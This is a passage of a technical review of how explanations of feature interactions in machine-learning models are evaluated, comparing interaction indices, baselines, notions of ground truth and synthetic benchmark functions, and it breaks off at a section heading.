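# Evaluating explanations of feature interactions: metrics, test datasets and user studies

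## Feature interactions and the problem of checking their explanations

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, called features, into an output such as a price, a class or a probability. A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more features that can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those features. An interaction explanation names the sets of features that interact, in a whole model or in a single prediction, and usually gives each set a score. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) surveyed the methods that produce such explanations in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, and ended by calling for better ways to validate them.

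The survey's simplest example comes from sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text such as a film review is favourable. The word "good" suggests praise and "not" on its own suggests very little, yet "not good" is a complaint. An explanation with one score per word has to include that effect in the scores of "not" and "good". The same problem occurs with tables of numbers. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, the introduction to the shapiq software library, gives the example of a model of Californian house prices and a house near San Francisco. With one score per input, longitude and latitude both appear to raise the price. When the library also scores pairs, latitude's own contribution almost disappears, because it mattered only in combination with longitude, which together with latitude fixes the location.

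Single scores can also hide the difference between two situations. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network whose output is high when exactly one of two switches is on and low otherwise. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method that scores inputs one at a time, gives the switches the same scores whether both are off or both are on. When both are off, nothing happens, but when both are on, two positive effects cancel.

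### Definition

Take the regression model

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂.

The terms w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are main effects, the parts of each input's effect that do not depend on the other inputs. The third term, w₃x₁x₂, is the interaction. If w₃ is zero, raising x₁ by one unit adds w₁ to the output whatever the value of x₂. Otherwise, it adds w₁ + w₃x₂, so the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

In their survey, Tsang and colleagues define interactions in terms of additivity, as most of the literature does. A function f contains an interaction among a set of inputs if and only if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of those inputs. For a pair, this means that f cannot be split into one part that does not depend on x₁ and another that does not depend on x₂. An interaction does not have to involve a product. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which returns the sum when it is positive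 and zero otherwise, contains an interaction between x₁ and x₂.

The order of an interaction is the number of inputs in it. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) gives the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which has an interaction of order 2 between x₁ and x₂ and one of order 3 among x₂, x₃ and x₄. When a set of inputs interacts, so does every smaller set of two or more inputs within it, so the pairs x₂ and x₃, x₂ and x₄, and x₃ and x₄ interact too. Detection methods use this rule to build large interactions out of pairs.

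### The four-corner difference

The definition settles whether an interaction exists. To measure one, run the model four times, with each of two inputs either present or absent, and compute

D = f(both present) − f(only first) − f(only second) + f(neither).

If the two inputs do not interact, f can be written as g(first) + h(second). Each value of g and h then enters D once with a plus and once with a minus, so D is zero. A non-zero D therefore proves an interaction. Regrouping the terms shows that D is also the effect of adding the first input when the second is present, minus the effect of adding it when the second is absent. In the regression model above, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, D = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) − w₁ − w₂ + 0 = w₃.

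Suppose a sentiment model returns −0.7 for "not good", −0.1 for "not" alone, +0.8 for "good" alone and 0 when both words are blank. Then D = −0.7 − (−0.1) − 0.8 + 0 = −1.4. The separate effects of the two words add up to +0.7, but the model returns −0.7 for the phrase. The difference of −1.4 is the interaction.

A model needs a value for every input, so to treat a feature as absent, the experimenter must choose a baseline, the value or distribution that stands in for the missing input. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses a zero vector, an out-of-vocabulary word or the feature's average over the training data, depending on the application. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) draws many background rows from the training data and averages the differences over them. The choice of baseline changes the score even when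 the model and input stay the same. For the product term w₃x₁x₂ and baseline values b₁ and b₂, the four corners give D = w₃(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). With w₃ = 3 and both inputs at 1, D is 3 if both baseline values are zero and 0.75 if both are one half.

When a model has more than two inputs, the difference D for a pair can depend on which other inputs are present. In the function x₁x₂x₃, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zero, the first two inputs have D = 1 when the third is present and D = 0 when it is absent. Each combination of present and absent inputs outside the pair is a context, so a model with p inputs has 2^(p−2) contexts for each pair, or 262,144 when p is 20. An interaction index combines the model's outputs on partial inputs into one score for each set of inputs, often by averaging differences like D over the contexts. For a set of three inputs, the difference has eight terms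 with alternating signs, and in general a set of k inputs needs 2^k model runs in each context.

All of this describes a local explanation, which concerns one prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or input space, and the two can differ. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) gives D = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With x₂ = −1 instead, D = 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The function has an interaction, but a local test at the first point would correctly find none, because the function is additive at the four corners used there.

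### Detection and attribution

Interaction detection is the task of finding which sets of inputs interact. Interaction attribution gives an interacting set a signed score for its contribution to a prediction. Several methods use the four-corner difference, D, for both tasks, but Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, argue against this using a review that contains the words "bad" and "awful". For example, suppose each word alone scores −0.8, the two together score −1.0, and neither scores 0. Then D = −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = +0.6. D correctly detects an interaction, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would have alone. But using +0.6 as an attribution would misleadingly imply that the two words together made the review more favourable, when they lowered its score to −1.0.

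Their alternative uses only two of the corners, f(both) − f(neither), which gives −1.0 and agrees with intuition. However, this score includes the main effects of both words and would be non-zero even for a pair that did not interact, so it makes sense only after a separate detector has identified the interacting sets.

Detection and attribution need different tests. A detector outputs a list or ranking of interactions, which an evaluator can compare with a list of the true ones. An attribution is a number, so an evaluator needs the true number to judge whether it is right. This also requires agreement on the formula that defines the number, and interaction indices use different formulas.

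Even a correct signed score doesn't fully describe an interaction. Oh points out that an OR function with both inputs active can receive the same pairwise score as an AND function with one input inactive. The score therefore doesn't show whether either input would be enough alone, as in the OR case, or whether one input blocks the other's effect, as in the AND case.

### The methods that recur

Friedman's H-statistic, presented in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), measures interactions across a whole model. It takes the model's average output as two inputs vary together, subtracts the average outputs as each varies alone, and gives the share of variance left over. Neural Interaction Detection (Tsang et al., 2017) is also global. It identifies candidate interactions from the weights of a feedforward neural network, on the principle that inputs can interact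 only if their paths meet at a common hidden unit.

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives the Shapley interaction index from axioms in cooperative game theory. When the index is applied to a model, features take the role of players, and the score for a pair is a weighted average of D over all contexts. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses the index to define SHAP interaction values for tree-based models, arranged in a matrix with main effects on the diagonal and pair scores everywhere else. Scores from the original index, summed over all sets, generally do not add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. Scores from the Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues do add up to this difference when summed over all sets up to a chosen maximum order.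 So do scores from *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022), which treats them as coefficients of a polynomial and picks those that best fit the model's outputs across all partial inputs.

Integrated Hessians, by Janizek and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients to itself. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope with respect to one input along a straight path from baseline to input, and the second application measures how much another input changed that total. The method needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in ReLU networks, so Janizek and colleagues first replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation. Archipelago, by Tsang and colleagues (2020), separates detecting interactions from scoring them. Its detector, ArchDetect, squares D and averages it over just two contexts, one with all other inputs present and one with all of them at the baseline. It then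 merges overlapping pairs into larger sets. Its scorer, ArchAttribute, is the two-corner difference described above.

### Why checking is harder than for single inputs

A model with p inputs has p single-feature scores, p(p−1)/2 pairs and 2^p subsets. For p = 20, that makes 20 scores, 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets, of which 1,048,555 contain two or more inputs. At ten seconds each, a person could review the pairs in about half an hour, but reviewing every subset of two or more inputs would take 121 days of continuous work. A model with 20 inputs is small. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method that scales to more than 1,000 features, and 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

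Researchers usually expect most of these sets not to interact. This is partly a hope, since *SPEX* relies on such sparsity and can fail without it. If the expectation holds, the share of sets classified correctly is a useless measure of success. Suppose 10 of 190 pairs interact. A detector that never finds anything is still right about 180 pairs, or 95 per cent. A detector that tests each pair separately and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the non-interacting ones will produce nine false alarms on average, almost as many as the 10 real interactions. Evaluators therefore have to measure recall, the share of true interactions that a method found, and precision, the share of its findings that were true.

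Both measures require a ground truth, a set of interactions known independently of the method under test, which nobody has for an ordinary trained model. Knowing the process that generated the data is not quite enough. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks, particularly when inputs are strongly correlated. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the training data, x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal as well, and a model may learn either one with hardly any loss of accuracy. An explanation that finds x₁x₂ in such a model describes the model correctly but may misdescribe the true relationship. The reverse can happen when a model fails to learn an interaction that the data contain. Anyone designing a fair test must therefore specify whether it checks explanations against the model or against the true relationship.

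Human judgement is less help in checking interactions than in checking single inputs. A doctor can look at twenty bars and object that the patient's postcode should not matter. It is much less clear what sign or size she should expect for the joint effect of age and body weight once both main effects are removed, and the "bad, awful" example suggests that her first guess about the sign may well be wrong. Displays can also be hard to read. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, only a few participants could read a two-feature heatmap correctly. Participants wanted to choose which pairs to look at. Because there are so many combinations, *EUCA* proposes that the system could suggest pairs and put those with significant interactions first, but then the method being checked would be selecting the pairs.

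### The call of 2021 and the tests since

The survey by Tsang and colleagues closes by recommending new ways to present interactions among several inputs, a closer link with causal inference, and research on how to convey interactions to users. Finally, for validation, it advocates automatic evaluation metrics and datasets, together with advanced user studies for qualitative evaluation. It does not specify what the metrics should measure or what the datasets should contain.

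The survey also compares attribution methods by the axioms they satisfy. Of the methods in its table, only Archipelago, which two of the survey's three authors helped to develop, satisfies all six. The table marks Shapley-Taylor as failing linearity and symmetry, although Dhamdhere and colleagues prove versions of both for it. The discrepancy probably arises because they state their axioms for features that are either present or absent, whereas the survey takes its list from work on continuous inputs. A formula can satisfy the axioms and still produce a worthless explanation. If the baseline is identical to the input, for example, every difference is zero, and the scores add up to the required total of zero.

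Researchers have since tried several kinds of test, some of which were already in use before 2021. Oh tests methods on functions with known interactions and on models fitted to data from those functions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses synthetic data in which one setting controls the strength of the interaction, and judges each explanation by the predictor it induces. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) adds interactions of known size to real answers from language models. Other tests use grey-box models, which are trained models whose rules are known with good confidence because their task could not be solved perfectly without those rules. Where no ground truth exists, deletion and retention tests remove or keep the inputs that an explanation names and measure how the output changes. *SPEX* includes a removal test. Other evaluations compare explanations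 with human annotations, as the Archipelago paper did in 2020, or put them in front of users. General benchmarks have begun to include interactions, though awkwardly. *XAI-Units* (2025) has a test model with interacting pairs but defines the correct answer separately for each feature, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) splits interaction explanations into individual tokens to compare them with other types of explanation.

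## What counts as the correct interaction

Researchers who test interaction explanations use the term "ground truth" for three different things. The first is the set of interactions in the process that produced the data, such as a joint effect of age and body weight on the risk of a disease. The second is the set of interactions in the fitted model. The third is the exact value of a chosen interaction index, which follows from the model once the input, the baseline and the formula are fixed. An explanation can be right in one of these senses and wrong in the others.

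A model can miss a real interaction. One of the test functions Oh uses is y = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, with independent inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A linear regression fitted to plenty of data from this process ends up close to x₁ + x₂ + 2.5x₃ + 2.5x₄ − 1.25, because a linear formula cannot include a product of inputs. The four-corner difference D for x₃ and x₄ is zero everywhere in that model, so a faithful explanation reports no interaction. An evaluator who judges the explanation against the process will count this as an error and give credit to a method that reports a product the model does not contain.

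A model can also contain an interaction that is absent from the process it models. Suppose the process is y = x₁ + x₂, with each input equally likely to be 0 or 1. A small decision tree splits on x₁ first, then on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. It returns 1 or 2 in that branch and the average, 0.5, in the other. The tree's predictions for the four input combinations give D = 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while the process has D = 0. Fitted models used in practice also contain spurious interactions, though in less crude forms.

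A scientist who uses a model to learn about a disease cares about the process that produced the data, while an auditor who asks why a bank's model refused a loan cares about the model itself, even if it describes borrowers badly. Most interaction explanations are claims about a model, so they should be judged against the model. Comparing them with the process tests the model and the explanation together, so a mismatch does not show which one is wrong.

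### One product, four scores

Even complete knowledge of the model doesn't determine a single correct interaction score. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. This is a three-way AND, so the output is 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 for the other seven partial inputs. For the pair (x₁, x₂), D is 0 with x₃ absent and 1 with x₃ present. Four common indices are weighted averages of these two numbers and differ only in the weights.

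The Möbius coefficient, which Tsai and colleagues use as the building block for the other indices, is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where v(T) is the model's output with only the inputs in T present. For a pair, this is D with everything else absent, so the score is 0. The Shapley interaction index gives a context with t other inputs present the weight t!(p − t − 2)!/(p − 1)!, where p is the number of inputs. With p = 3 both weights are 1/2, and so is the score.

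The order-2 Shapley-Taylor index has the weight (2/p) ÷ C(p − 1, t), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the example, the weight is 2/3 for the context without x₃ and 1/3 for the context with it, and the score is 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues also describe the index as a process that puts the inputs in a random order and computes D with only those inputs present that come before both members of the pair. In the example, x₃ comes before both in a third of all orders.

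For order-2 Faith-Shap, the weight for a pair is 6(t + 1)!(p − t − 1)!/(p + 1)!, which is again 1/2 for both contexts. A separate formula gives the single-input scores by correcting each Möbius coefficient for the higher-order terms the explanation leaves out. For x₁, the correction is −(2/3) × C(2, 2)/C(4, 3) = −1/6. The Möbius coefficient of x₁ is zero, so its score is also −1/6.

The table's second function is the majority vote of three inputs, which returns 1 when at least two are present. Its D is 1 when the third input is absent and −1 when it is present.

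| Index | Weight with third input absent | Weight with third input present | Pair score, x₁x₂x₃ | Pair score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each of these numbers is correct for what its method measures. The Möbius coefficient measures what the pair adds when no other input is present, which is nothing here because the product stays at 0 without x₃. The Shapley interaction index measures how much x₂ changes the Shapley value of x₁, its average contribution over all orders of adding the inputs. With x₂ always present, the function is x₁x₃ and the Shapley value of x₁ is 1/2; with x₂ absent it is 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each input the change in output it produces alone, here 0, and divides the rest of the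 total change among the pairs. Faith-Shap's best-fitting formula returns −1/6 when one input is present, 1/6 when two are and 1 when all three are, against true values of 0, 0 and 1. The score of −1/6 comes from approximating a three-way product with terms for at most two inputs, and x₁ never actually lowers the output.

The Shapley value is the only single-input score that satisfies four axioms: the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input without effect gets zero, and the scores add up to the change in output. Tsai and colleagues point out that many interaction indices satisfy the natural extensions of these axioms, so the designer of an index has to add a further requirement, and people disagree about what it should be.

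The case for each addition then rests largely on intuitions about simple functions. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, and expect main effects of 1 and an equal split of c among the three pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives these values. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2 instead of c. For a product of n inputs, its total is n/2 times what it should be. The paper also derives main effects for that index by subtraction and reports them as 1 − c/3. Its formula gives 1 − c/6, but the paper's objection still holds because a large c makes the main effects negative in either case. Faith-Shap also gives 1 − c/6, so the objection applies to it too.

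Tsai and colleagues give an example that goes the other way. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each participant adds 1 to the payoff, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1. A pair score near −0.1 seems right. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, and the Shapley interaction index gives 0. Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, because nobody achieves anything alone, so the single scores are zero and the whole payoff of 5.5 is divided among the 55 pairs. An evaluator who checked only the sign of the interaction would get a different answer from each index.

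Much of the difficulty comes from limiting explanations to pairs of features. A Faith-Shap pair score of 1/2 could come from the function x₁x₂/2 or from the three-way product x₁x₂x₃. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove more generally in *INSTASHAP* that Faith-Shap of order k can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the class has no interactions of order k + 1 or higher. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept the same limitation for Shapley-Taylor, whose highest-order scores also include the effects of all interactions above that order. Raising the order reduces the ambiguity but makes the explanation longer.

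### Equal scores for opposite logic

Even when the indices agree, a correct pair score can be consistent with opposite logic, as in Oh's comparison of OR and AND. Two inputs have only one context, so all four indices equal D. Each input is 0 or 1, and an absent input takes each value half the time.

The function OR returns 1 if either input is 1. At (1, 1), its average output is 1 with both inputs present, 1 with only one present, and 3/4 with neither, so D = 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. The function AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. At (1, 0), its average output is 0 with both inputs present, 1/2 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₂ present, and 1/4 with neither, so D = 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4.

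x₁ also has the same effects in both cases. It adds 1/4 on its own and nothing once x₂ is present. But x₂ alone raises the output by 1/4 in the OR case and lowers it by 1/4 in the AND case. Oh uses this effect of the remaining inputs to label x₁ as "redundant" in the OR case and "gated" in the AND case. When he tried to assign the labels using only the score of x₁ and the pair score, the procedure never distinguished the two cases. It could distinguish them once he included the summed scores of the other inputs, so the information is in the full set of scores but not in the interaction score itself. An evaluator who compares only interaction scores therefore gives the highest rating to an explanation that leaves the user with the wrong account of the interaction.

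### Non-additivity and attribution

The pair "bad, awful" has a positive D, which is misleading as an attribution. The pair comes from a review that Janizek and colleagues used to demonstrate Integrated Hessians and that Tsang and colleagues later simplified to "bad terrible awful horrible movie" in the Archipelago paper. The methods compared with Archipelago gave no negative score to any of their top-ranked interactions, although the review is clearly hostile.

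Tsang and colleagues turn their objection to D into an axiom called Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of non-overlapping sets of inputs, each set's score should equal the value of its function. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the pair (x₁, x₂) should get a score of x₁x₂. Their score, f(both) − f(neither), satisfies the axiom given a suitable baseline. They show that Shapley-Taylor, the Shapley interaction index and Integrated Hessians violate it.

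A defender of D can reply that D measures how far the pair's effect departs from the sum of its parts, while the Archipelago score measures the pair's total effect. With other words at the baseline, the total equals the effect of the first word alone, plus the effect of the second alone, plus D. For "bad, awful", with the scores supposed earlier, that is −0.8 − 0.8 + 0.6 = −1.0. Someone who reads all three entries of a Shapley-Taylor explanation for a two-word review can therefore add them to get the total. The axiom doesn't settle which measure is correct, because it already requires the score to be the total.

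The reply seems right about correctness, but the objection seems to identify a real problem with presentation. A display that shows +0.6 between two hostile words, without the −0.8 on each, will mislead most readers. The total, however, hides information when sets overlap. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), Archipelago merges all three variables into one set with a score of 2, so its user cannot see that x₁ and x₃ have no interaction. D gives 1 for x₁ and x₂, 1 for x₂ and x₃, and 0 for x₁ and x₃. A test that uses the total as the true value for D, or D as the true value for the total, will fail a method that correctly computed what it was designed to compute.

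### Absent inputs and correlated inputs

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a score as well as its size. For the term 5x₁x₂ at the input (0.9, 0.1), a baseline of zero gives D = 5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.45. With background data in which the inputs are independent and average 0.5, the mean D is 5 × 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.8. Oh therefore warns against reading the sign of the score as the sign of the term in the model.

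Changing the baseline can even change the order of an interaction in the same model. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), moving the baseline of x₃ from 0 to 1/2 while leaving the others at 0 raises the Möbius coefficient of the pair (x₁, x₂) from 0 to 1/2 and lowers that of the triple from 1 to 1/2. Half of what was a pure three-way interaction is now counted as pairwise.

When inputs are correlated, we must also choose how to replace the absent ones. Marginal replacement draws their values without regard to the inputs that are present. Conditional replacement draws them from cases that match the present inputs. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) uses the model f = X₁ + X₃ with an extra input, X₂, that the model does not use but that causes X₃ and always equals it. Here we take X₁ and X₂ to be independent, each equal to 1 half the time, and explain the input (1, 1, 1).

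Under marginal replacement, the average output is 1 with neither X₂ nor X₃ present, 1 with only X₂, 1.5 with only X₃ and 1.5 with both, so D = 1.5 − 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. Under conditional replacement, knowing X₂ fixes X₃, so the output with only X₂ present is also 1.5, and D = 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.5. Conditional replacement therefore gives a nonzero interaction between X₂ and X₃, even though the model ignores X₂.

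That is an error if the goal is to learn which inputs the program combines, a goal called being true to the model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes this point formally. Shapley-Taylor satisfies an axiom called Functional Null, which concerns inputs that the function does not use, with marginal replacement but not with conditional replacement.

But marginal replacement has to run the model on cases with X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0, which never occur, and a trained model's output there may be arbitrary. Enouen and Liu, who use conditional replacement, object that the alternatives give too much weight to the model's formula and too little to the statistics of its inputs. For someone who wants to be true to the data, −0.5 is informative because it shows that once either input is known, the other adds nothing. They call this interaction redundant, and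 call an interaction synergistic when the inputs together contribute something they don't contribute separately. In their account, a synergistic interaction term has a positive covariance with the model's output and a redundant one has a negative covariance. They also show that Shapley values and Faith-Shap scores cannot distinguish the two kinds.

An interaction score can be "true to the data" without being "true to the process". If the outcome really is X₁ + X₃, the process contains no interaction between X₂ and X₃, and the −0.5 comes entirely from their correlation. Conditional scores also depend on which inputs are listed. In this example, the Shapley value of X₃ is 0.5 without X₂ on the list and 0.25 with it, although the model computes the same thing. Neither kind of replacement is enough for advice on what to change, because that requires knowledge of the causal structure, which the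 correlation doesn't reveal. Here, changing X₂ in the world would change X₃ and so the output, but changing X₃ directly would leave X₂ as it was.

### Whether real models have a known answer

A sceptic could argue that nobody can check explanations of real models, because checking an explanation requires a known correct answer and real models don't have one. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also says that no oracle exists to supply the true explanation of a real model. The paper covers scores for single inputs, but interactions only make the problem harder.

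The correct interactions are usually unknown for the process behind real data, but some can be established for a fitted model. In any model that can be run, four runs with a non-zero D prove that two inputs interact. Proving that they don't is harder, because D could be non-zero in a context or at a value nobody tried. Sometimes the model's structure provides the proof. For example, if no path through any tree of a forest tests both inputs, they cannot interact.

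The exact value of an interaction index can be computed for an ordinary trained model if it has few enough inputs. Tsai and colleagues took a BERT language model that classifies film reviews, chose 50 texts of 15 words, and ran the model on all 32,768 partial versions of each. They did the same for an XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, with 17 inputs and 131,072 partial versions. A model with 50 inputs would need about 10¹⁵ runs, although some algorithms for tree ensembles compute SHAP interaction values exactly without trying every subset.

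Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, argues more generally that the correct answer is missing because the explanation hasn't been defined. If we define the explanation as a statistical quantity, such as the expected change in the model's output when an input changes, it has a true value that we can estimate. An explanation is then wrong if it isn't close to that value or doesn't converge on it with more data. D averaged over background rows is a quantity of this kind. With 100 rows, Oh puts the sampling variability of his interaction component at about 8 per cent of the input's total importance.

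The drawback of this reply is that it makes correctness relative to the definition. A method can estimate its own index perfectly even if that index is the wrong one for the user's question. Tsai and colleagues found that Faith-Shap reached a given accuracy on the film reviews with about 890 model runs, against about 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. They compared each estimate with the exact value of its own index, so the result shows which index takes the fewest runs to estimate, not which one to choose. Ghidini herself leaves usefulness as a separate question that may need people to answer it.

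Evaluators often take the coefficients of a linear model as the truth for every input, but Rawal and colleagues argue that a local explanation should vary from input to input. They also object to known answers that depend only on the input, such as a "correct" region of an image marked without regard to what the model used. Both objections are sound, but they apply only to badly chosen answers. For the term c·x₁x₂, the coefficient c is the same for every input, whereas D changes with both the input and the model.

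The premise that checking an explanation requires a known answer is even weaker. A single non-zero D is enough to refute the claim that features do not interact, and whoever computes it need not know the full list of interactions. Rawal and colleagues reject the premise outright and judge an explanation by how well the inputs it names predict the model's output on real cases. They also insist that an evaluation should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. But in Sivill and Flach's example, X₂ predicts the output exactly as well as X₃, so their test cannot penalise an explanation for naming an input the model never uses. The test avoids the need for a known answer partly because it measures something closer to whether an explanation is "true to the data".

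Experimenters can test an explanation method on functions whose interactions they wrote themselves, then rely on it for other models if the conditions are similar enough, just as engineers calibrate a thermometer at known temperatures before using it elsewhere. Each explanation therefore doesn't have to be checked on the very model it describes, contrary to what the sceptic assumes. It is still uncertain whether the test functions resemble real models closely enough, in their number of inputs, the order of their interactions and the correlations in their data, for success on them to carry over.

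## Tests on functions with known interactions

The oldest way to test an interaction detector is to write a formula, list the sets of inputs that interact in it, run the detector and compare its ranking with the list. If the detector queries the formula directly, as if it were a trained model, the list follows from the definition of an interaction and any mistake comes from the detector. The experimenter can instead generate data from the formula, fit a model to the data and run the detector on that model, but then a mistake may come from the detector or from the fit.

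### Scoring a ranking

The five inputs of the function f = 4x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅ form ten pairs, and only (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) interact. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.90 to (x₁, x₂), 0.30 to (x₁, x₅), 0.25 to (x₃, x₄) and at most 0.10 to each of the other seven pairs.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting pair, with ties counting as half. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such comparisons. The pair (x₁, x₂) scores higher in all eight of its comparisons and (x₃, x₄) in seven, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a detector that gives every pair the same score has an AUC of 0.5. Precision@k is the share of true pairs among the k highest-scoring ones, and experimenters usually set k to the number of true pairs. The top two pairs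 in the example include one true pair, so precision@2 is 0.5.

The two measures can differ much more when most pairs do not interact. Suppose that 10 of 190 pairs interact, and that a detector ranks ten non-interacting pairs first and the ten interacting pairs next. Each interacting pair outranks 170 of the 180 non-interacting pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.94, but precision@10 is zero because none of the top ten pairs interact.

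Neither measure works for a purely additive function, because it has no truly interacting pairs. Such a function is still the cleanest check for false alarms, and *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) includes one as a control in a benchmark for scores of single actions. For such a function, an experimenter can use the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-interacting pairs that the detector reports at a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector in the example reports one of the eight non-interacting pairs, a rate of 12.5 per cent. The experimenter can also record the largest score of any non-interacting pair, relative to the spread of the model's output.

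To test attribution, the experimenter has to compare the method's scores with analytic values. If a function contains the term c·xᵢxⱼ and the inputs are independent, the average of D over the background data is c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the averages of the two inputs. The experimenter can calculate this value at many points and correlate it with the scores. Scores that were all twice the analytic value would still correlate perfectly, so the correlation tests the pattern of the scores but not their size.

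### From one formula to ten

Much of the early work relied on a single function, which the statistician Giles Hooker used in 2004:

F(x) = π^(x₁x₂)·√(2x₃) − sin⁻¹(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀)·√(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

The interacting sets are (x₁, x₂, x₃), (x₃, x₅), (x₇, x₈, x₉, x₁₀) and (x₂, x₇), which together contain 11 of the 45 possible pairs. The input x₄ acts alone, and x₆ does not appear.

In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) used this function to test a detector built on an ensemble of regression trees. They trained the ensemble once without restrictions and once with no single tree allowed to use both inputs of a given pair. If the two inputs do not interact, the restriction should not reduce accuracy, because separate trees can handle them. They concluded that the pair interacts if the restricted ensemble predicted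 new data worse by more than three standard deviations of the unrestricted ensemble's error.

Before testing any pairs, they dropped the inputs that hardly helped prediction. This removed x₆, as it should, but also x₈, which had virtually no influence on the output. In their data x₈ lies between 0.6 and 1, so the factor √(1/x₈) only varies between 1 and 1.29. Dropping it left 28 pairs to test and excluded three of the 11 true pairs. Excluding them was reasonable, but it shows that a list of interactions taken from the formula can include some that are too weak to matter in the data, and an evaluator has to decide whether missing those counts as an error.

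According to the Neural Interaction Detection paper by Tsang and colleagues, the researchers who reused the function include Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), whose *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* adds selected pairwise interactions to an otherwise additive model. Tsang and colleagues put the same function first among their ten tests. Each test function has ten inputs and a mixture of pairwise and higher-order interactions. They generated 30,000 data points from each function and scored every method by its AUC over pairs, counting all pairs within a larger interaction as true interactions.

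By then Hooker's function was too easy to show much difference between most methods. Additive Groves and a hierarchical lasso (a regression that shrinks unneeded terms to zero) scored 1.00, Neural Interaction Detection scored 0.97 or 0.995 depending on the network, and two-way analysis of variance scored 0.992. Only a statistic from RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's method, scored clearly lower, at 0.754.

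The second function has the same interacting sets, but its inputs range from −1 to 1. Analysis of variance fell to 0.468 on it, the lasso to 0.636 and Additive Groves to 0.88, so the near-perfect scores on Hooker's function had depended on the range of the inputs. The first term partly explains the drop. To allow for negative inputs, it uses √(2|x₃|), which has the same value at 0.5 and −0.5. Analysis of variance and the lasso test for products such as x₁x₃, in which the positive and negative halves of x₃ now cancel.

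Averaged over all ten functions, Neural Interaction Detection scored 0.92, Additive Groves 0.87, RuleFit 0.764, analysis of variance 0.721 and the lasso 0.698. Each method also fits its own kind of model, so these scores reflect both the model and the detector. The sixth function, for example, includes a three-way interaction, √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). Tsang and colleagues tried a plain network and one with separate small networks for the main effects. The second network approximated the term as a sum of three independent parabolas, one per input, and its AUC dropped to 0.70, against 0.98 for the plain network. A detector that finds no interaction in that sum describes the model correctly, but it scores lower because the test checks its results against the original formula.

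Tsang and colleagues also used the ten functions to design their method. They compared six rules, including the mean and the minimum, for combining the weights that lead from several inputs to one hidden unit. They chose the minimum because it recovered the most correct interactions on these functions, and then compared the finished method with other methods on the same functions. Reusing the functions probably gave their method only a small advantage, since they chose from only six rules, but a second set of functions would have avoided it.

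### Archipelago's four functions

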